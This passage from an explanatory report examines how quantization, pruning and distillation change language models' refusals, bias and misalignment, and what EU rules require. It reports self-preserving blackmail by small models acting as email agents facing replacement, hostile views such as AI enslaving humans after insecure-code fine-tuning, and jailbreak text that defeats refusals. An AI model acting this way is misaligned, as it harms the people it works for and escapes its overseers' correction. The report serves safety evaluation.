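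The FAR.AI researchers themselves depended on quantization. At 16 bits, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, more than their eight graphics processors could hold, so they used a version with 8-bit weights. That version scored 0.85 on biology without safeguards. Eight such processors are still expensive, but the second argument's premises about knowledge and hardware are strong for moderate quantization. They are much weaker for heavy pruning, which often destroys knowledge too.

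### Refusal after pruning

Refusals depend partly on a single direction in a model's activations, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) looked for this direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after compression. Adding the direction to the compressed models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, so it still controlled refusal.

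Quantization left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99. Pruning half the weights changed it more. The last two columns below show how often the models failed to refuse 100 harmful requests, with and without extra text designed to defeat refusals:

| Model | Similarity to original direction | Not refused | Not refused, with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
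| Llama 2 7B, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample text | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general instructions as sample text | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Smallest weights deleted | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refusals as sample text | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, general instructions as sample text | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. But their own results fit this explanation poorly, because in both models the version of Wanda that shifted the direction further did less harm to refusal. Part of the apparent shift also comes from the method, which picks the most effective layer and token position separately for each model and so sometimes compares directions from different layers or positions.

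The 60% is also hard to interpret because Chhabra and Khalili counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even gibberish. Deleting the smallest weights does far more damage than Wanda, and it also lowered Llama 2's scores on ordinary tests, so some of those responses may have been useless. Wanda barely changed how often plain requests were refused.

The researchers also tried a repair that strengthens the original refusal direction in one layer's weights. It reduced the 60% by about a fifth, with no significant loss on general tests.

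### Refusal after quantization

A quantized model can refuse less often even when its refusal direction is almost unchanged. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven of them used GPTQ or AWQ, a method that protects the most important weights by rescaling them before rounding to 4 bits. In seven of the eleven, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of answers held up. The refusal direction's similarity to the original model's stayed above 0.97 in every version where Kadadekar measured it.

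Refusal fell the most in Llama 3.2 1B, by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. The model's answers also became about 8 points more similar to the reference answers. Rounding shouldn't improve a model, so the quantized versions may have answered in a different style, or the tests may have differed in something besides rounding. The number of bits can't be the whole cause of the drop in refusal. With a common 4-bit setting of GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, refusal as scored by a judge model changed by less than 3 points in all six models.

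Other tests show smaller losses. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, used four benchmarks, including 1,067 questions of their own that a model should often decline to answer. This table gives the percentage of safe responses to those questions, as judged by another language model:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
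|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The expanded study covers 66 quantized variants of four models and again found that no method was consistently best. Methods that train the model during quantization were less safe. One of these is QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model on top of its 4-bit weights. Le also identifies QLoRA as a risk in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*. With such methods, it is hard to tell whether the rounding or the training weakened the refusals.

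Kharinaev and colleagues also had five linguists read the Llama responses and separate out those too broken to judge. Quantizing to 2 bits with QUIP# lowered the share of safe responses by 11.8 points. Unsafe responses rose by 6.1 points, from 7.4% to 13.5%, and errors such as gibberish rose by 5.6 points. Nearly half of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from incoherent responses. At 4 bits with QUIK, neither unsafe responses nor errors changed much.

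Refusal also survived in some other models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that after GPTQ quantization, Gemma 7B still responded safely to about 93% of harmful requests in English, but its rate in Korean fell from 51% to 44%. According to *QuantiBias* (2026), quantized models still refused harmful requests but volunteered more stereotypes when answering open-ended questions.

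Quantization sometimes weakens refusal badly, but often barely affects it. This matters less for deliberate misuse of open-weight models than the second argument implies. The linguists judged 37% of responses unsafe from a version of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed, nearly three times the share at 2 bits. An attacker who can remove refusals doesn't need compression to weaken the safeguards. Accidental weakening is a bigger concern when a company ships a quantized model in a product, where users can't change the weights.

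### Damaged models and recovery training

A model that refuses less is dangerous only if its answers are useful. The four small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned refused far fewer unsafe requests than before, but they also lost nearly all their ability to call functions and solve mathematics problems, so they would have been much less useful to a malicious user.

Losing instruction following similarly limits misuse. To get help with a harmful project, a person has to specify what they want, correct mistakes and ask for the next step. An agent also has to format its commands exactly. A model that rambles or ignores half of a request can't reliably follow such instructions or produce such commands, even if it knows all the relevant facts. This is the strongest support for the first argument, and it applies more to heavily pruned models than to 4-bit ones.

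The protection doesn't last if someone retrains the model. Brief recovery training restored most of the function calling in three of those four models, and some of the instruction following in all of them. Refusal returns only if the training includes safety examples. Without them, the retrained Qwen model refused only half of unsafe requests.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal even in an uncompressed model. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,000 safe responses, many of them refusals. Compliance with harmful requests about biology rose from 0% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 2% to 26% in the 1-billion-parameter model. The training also lowered the 8B model's score on simple trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.81. A developer who repairs a pruned model with ordinary instruction data could therefore make it less safe while making it more useful.

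That outcome isn't inevitable. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. The four agent models had received extra safety training just beforehand and were not pruned, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to recovery training.

### Distillation of one company's model by another

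Distillation can spread capabilities without anyone obtaining the original weights. A company can send prompts to a competitor's model and train its own on the replies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly by publication. OpenAI took a similar position to Anthropic, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026).

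In a later disclosure in September, Anthropic linked 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, three US agencies, including the FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

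The companies mostly sought skills rather than facts, and Anthropic lists reasoning, coding and tool use as the main targets. Harmful projects need these capabilities, and small or heavily pruned models tend to lack them. The models DeepSeek distilled from its own R1 show a similar division, since they came close to R1 on reasoning but recalled far fewer facts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) also describes research in which training on a more capable model's outputs closed more of the gap in harmful capabilities.

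Anthropic argues that such students are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous capabilities spread without them. Whether refusals pass to the student depends on the training text. An and colleagues showed that a base model learns to refuse from examples of refusals, even without the requests that prompted them. A company that collects only coding sessions and worked solutions will have few such examples, and the FAR.AI results suggest that training on that data could weaken the refusals its model already has.

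The student's developer can still add safeguards, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The teacher's refusals also keep some harmful material out of the student's training text, much as distillation from a teacher with a suppressed skill can leave the student without that skill. Refusals protect less against hacking, because it draws on ordinary programming skill that appears freely in the teacher's outputs.

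### How much a student can learn from text

Sceptics reply that training a model on another model's output text alone is inefficient. The text contains only the tokens the teacher model produced, without the probabilities of the alternatives, and it may leave out the reasoning behind an answer. Even with full probabilities, Lu and Liu's student models did only slightly better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. The amount of text is also small compared with pretraining. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain Qwen3.

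But the companies were using this text to train models that were already pretrained, and short, targeted training can change what such a model does. DeepSeek produced its R1 student models by training capable Llama and Qwen models on text alone. Anthropic also describes uses beyond imitation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished responses. Other prompts generated tasks for a student to practice on. The student learns from its own attempts at these tasks, so the objection about copied text doesn't apply to this kind of training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax found the outputs valuable.

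None of this measures how much the students gained. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies approach the performance of leading US models with far less computing power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. The US agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the first version of R1, so that entry can only concern later versions.

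Independent evidence is desirable because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on the distilled text and one on an equal amount of other text, and compare their skills and refusals.

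## Consequences for safety evaluation

Safety tests are expensive, so people often rely on results from a different model. A company may release a quantized model because the original passed its tests. Researchers may study a dangerous behavior in a small model because they can't afford a large one, and forecasters may extend a trend from small models to a larger model that nobody has built.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

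Developers usually justify releasing a compressed model by comparing its average scores with the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers, mainly in the Llama 2 and Yi chat models. They counted flips, answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Six quantization methods changed average accuracy by no more than 2%, but all except 8-bit GPTQ caused many flips, up to 13.6% of answers.

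*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites this result as "5-13.6%" of answers flipping. The original study doesn't give that range. It reports that flips can reach 5% or more, and gives 13.6% as the highest figure in a summary of seven tests. Some of its results fall outside the range. Llama 2 70B had flip rates of 3% to 8% at 4 bits, and large models had rates of 12% to 30% on school mathematics.

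An example shows how flips cancel out. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the original's right answers on MMLU changed, as did 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose the original got 600 of 1,000 questions right, and that half of the changed wrong answers became right:

| Original answer | Answer after quantization | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 570 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 26 |
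| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 27 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 347 |

Accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.6%, although 56 answers flip between correct and incorrect. If these were safety questions, the average would not show that the released model is unsafe on 30 questions where the original was safe.

The numbers of correct answers gained and lost nearly match because the original model gives its wrong answers a smaller lead over the alternatives. In Llama 2 70B, the gap in probability between the two most likely options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers, though only some of them become right.

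Flips may matter even on questions where the model was almost undecided. When Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two-turn conversations, the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Pruning also caused flips. As the researchers removed more of Llama 2 13B's weights with Wanda, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

### Bias after quantization

Changes in individual responses also cancel out in average scores on tests of social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, made 50 quantized versions of ten instruct models and tested them on 13 datasets. Even where the average bias score didn't change significantly, 13% to 14% of responses flipped on two multiple-choice datasets and 21% on a set of conversations. The 21% is less certain because another model judged the conversations,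 and on some open-ended datasets about half of the changes measured this way were false.

Averages also hid differences between social groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. The paper reports a range from −14.1% to +18.6% "within the same model", but in its detailed results the first figure is for Qwen2.5 14B and the second is for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

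Average bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases with 8-bit rounding, compared with 9% to 13% with the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Quantization also changed which models were least biased. On the conversations, Qwen2.5 3B moved from fifth place to first after 4-bit rounding, so a developer who chose a model before quantizing it could have chosen the wrong one.

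Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models at five precision levels. They used 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people of different ages is bad with technology. The right answer is always that one can't tell. They asked each question five times and selected those on which the original never gave the stereotyped answer. This table shows how many of those questions drew a stereotyped answer at least once after quantization:

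| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Perplexity was a poor predictor of new bias. At 4 bits, Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity but the most newly biased answers. (The abstract puts the rise at under 3% for all three models, which contradicts the paper's table.) Some of these changes would also occur if the original model answered the same questions again, but the low figures at 8 bits suggest that this effect is small.

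Rath and Maliakkal's averages suggest that quantized models mainly became more willing to judge people without evidence. Between the original precision and 3 bits, "can't tell" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which go against the stereotype, must therefore have risen by almost the same amount, from about 6% to about 13%. These similar increases seem at odds with the paper's conclusion that quantized models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining. Judging people without evidence is still harmful when the judgment doesn't follow a stereotype.

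### Bias after pruning

The pruning study used the same questions. Rath and Maliakkal describe a paradox in which Wanda preserves perplexity best but increases bias most:

| Model | Rise in perplexity, 50% pruned | Stereotyped answers, original | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |

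Only Mistral fits that description. At 50% pruning, its perplexity hardly changed, while its share of stereotyped answers nearly doubled, to well above the one-third expected from guessing. In the other two models, perplexity rose sharply and bias stayed the same. A developer who relied on perplexity would have released Mistral and rejected the other two.

The figures at 70% need correcting for chance. Rath and Maliakkal report that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions drew a stereotyped answer at that level, with Gemma the worst. But Gemma was guessing, since it gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time, "can't tell" 33.7% and the third option 33.1%. A model that guesses independently five times on each question will pick the stereotyped answer at least once on 87% of questions.

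Von Rad and colleagues compared compression methods and likewise found that a model can keep its performance without keeping its safety. Distilled students also need their own tests, because inspecting the training text may not reveal a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that students can become misaligned when trained only on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

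### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Evaluators who test only small models can underestimate emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI doesn't publish these models' sizes, and their training may also differ.

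Betley and colleagues think that a model has to infer a malicious intention behind the insecure code it is trained on and apply that intention elsewhere, which would be surprisingly advanced reasoning for a weak model. If they are right, a small model tested in place of a larger one would look safe because it can't make the inference.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how well aligned the copies' completions of 240 neutral sentences were. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly less aligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both random seeds. But the size at which models become misaligned seems to depend on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite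 an experiment that trained models on bad medical advice, in which Qwen3-32B was misaligned in about 42% of cases and the 8B model in at most 9%.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on answers the models had given to harmful requests when prompted with an encouraging cue. The larger the model, the more its misalignment increased, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smaller models complied with more harmful requests before this training, so they had less room to get worse.

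In a broader comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They found no clear link between size and susceptibility, however, though they used only one seed. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misbehavior can misbehave in quite different ways, so a small model may be a poor stand-in for a large one even when their rates match.

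#### Blackmail in small models

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (2026) reports an experiment in which differences between families outweighed size. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic had found blackmail rates of 80% to 96% in leading models. The new test ran seven smaller models 100 times each, and ran five of them again with a system prompt stating that all strategies were acceptable:

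| Model | Blackmail | Mentioned using the affair | Blackmail with permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 95% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% | 53% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 29% | Not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 23% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model blackmailed the executive nine times as often as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model blackmailed slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. A model with a true blackmail rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no blackmail in 100 runs.

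The zeros also have different causes. Phi-4 wrote coherent responses and declined to use the affair, even with permission. Llama 3 8B produced incoherent text under the permissive prompt, so its score there is not evidence of restraint.

Testing a small model in place of a larger one is therefore likely to understate risks that depend on abilities the small model lacks, such as inferring intent or following a long plan. It may not understate risks that require little ability, such as complying with harmful requests, which the smallest Qwen2.5 model did far more often than the largest. A behavior observed in a small model doesn't require a large one, but failing to observe it there is weak evidence about larger models. In some model families, larger models may also be better at recognizing tests.

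### Forecasts from smaller models

Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a forecast can depend on the seed. The table gives the difference in alignment between the copies trained on secure and insecure code, on a scale from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences:

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
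| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The smallest affected model has 235 billion parameters with the first seed and 30 billion with the second, so a forecaster with one run per model could have reported either threshold. Part of the difference comes from using statistical significance as the cutoff, since an effect of 1.02 points was significant in one model while an effect of 1.34 points was not in another. The seeds affected only the fine-tuning, so repeating the pretraining could add more variation.

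Training length also matters. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment by step 8 of 40, though it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. A small model that shows no misalignment after a short run might still develop it in a longer one.

Extrapolating a trend across model families can even get its direction wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment increased with size across 13 models, including GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.67). They cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that found a correlation of similar strength in the opposite direction. The earlier result was not statistically significant, but anyone who extended its trend would have predicted very little misalignment in the largest models.

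Forecasts within one model family have a better basis, as the steady rise in the Qwen3 self-distillation experiment suggests. But misalignment fell in the smallest model, so anyone who tested only that size would have missed the problem. Snell and colleagues' method for predicting new capabilities also could predict only a short way ahead. Such forecasts can help a developer decide when to start testing for a risk, but they are too uncertain to justify skipping the test.

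### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The chapter's main provisions on model versions and reassessment cover some compressed models indirectly, though they don't mention pruning, quantization or distillation.

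According to the glossary, "there may be many different versions of the same model". For risk assessment, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including those that "are used widely", so the assessment would cover a popular quantized version. Developers must also update their safety report if "the model's capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". If they made the change deliberately, they must finish a full reassessment before releasing it. The developer initially decides whether a change is material.

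An exemption weakens this protection by letting a developer skip independent outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin. Compressed models will usually meet this condition, because compression rarely improves scores. Another is "no known differences" in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A loss of refusals could violate this second condition, but only if someone has tested for that loss.

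Outsiders who compress someone else's model have fewer duties under the rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a Qwen3 model, that would mean training on roughly 12 trillion more tokens, far more than quantization or brief recovery training uses. The original developer's duties continue after release, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, but they cover its own model and not every copy that others make.

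The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists company safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, whose open-weight models anyone can compress. The list doesn't show whether any of the five frameworks requires separate tests of distilled, pruned or quantized versions of a model.

### Testing the released version

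The evidence supports testing the exact version that users will get, with the same compression, system prompt and response format. A comparison with the original could proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the noise.** Run the original model twice and count the answers that change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does this by varying the batch size and the order of the questions. If 1% of answers change without compression and 6% change with it, compression probably accounts for about 5 points.
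2. **Compare item by item.** Give both versions the same prompts, and count changes from safe to unsafe separately from changes in the other direction. Do the same for each social group in tests of bias.
3. **Vary the format.** Have the model choose an answer, write it freely and write it in the format that the product uses. Wang and Bagci's results show that damage can be slight in one format and severe in another.
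4. **Correct for chance and incoherence.** Use chance-corrected scores, and count gibberish separately from both refusals and harmful answers. Otherwise a broken model can look biased, as Gemma did at 70% pruning, or safe, as Llama 3 8B did in the blackmail test.

The number of prompts limits what such a test can rule out. If none of 300 prompts produces a new failure, the true rate of new failures could still be about 1%. A test of the same size is more likely to catch changes if it includes many prompts on which the original model was uncertain. Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely as confident ones to change after quantization.
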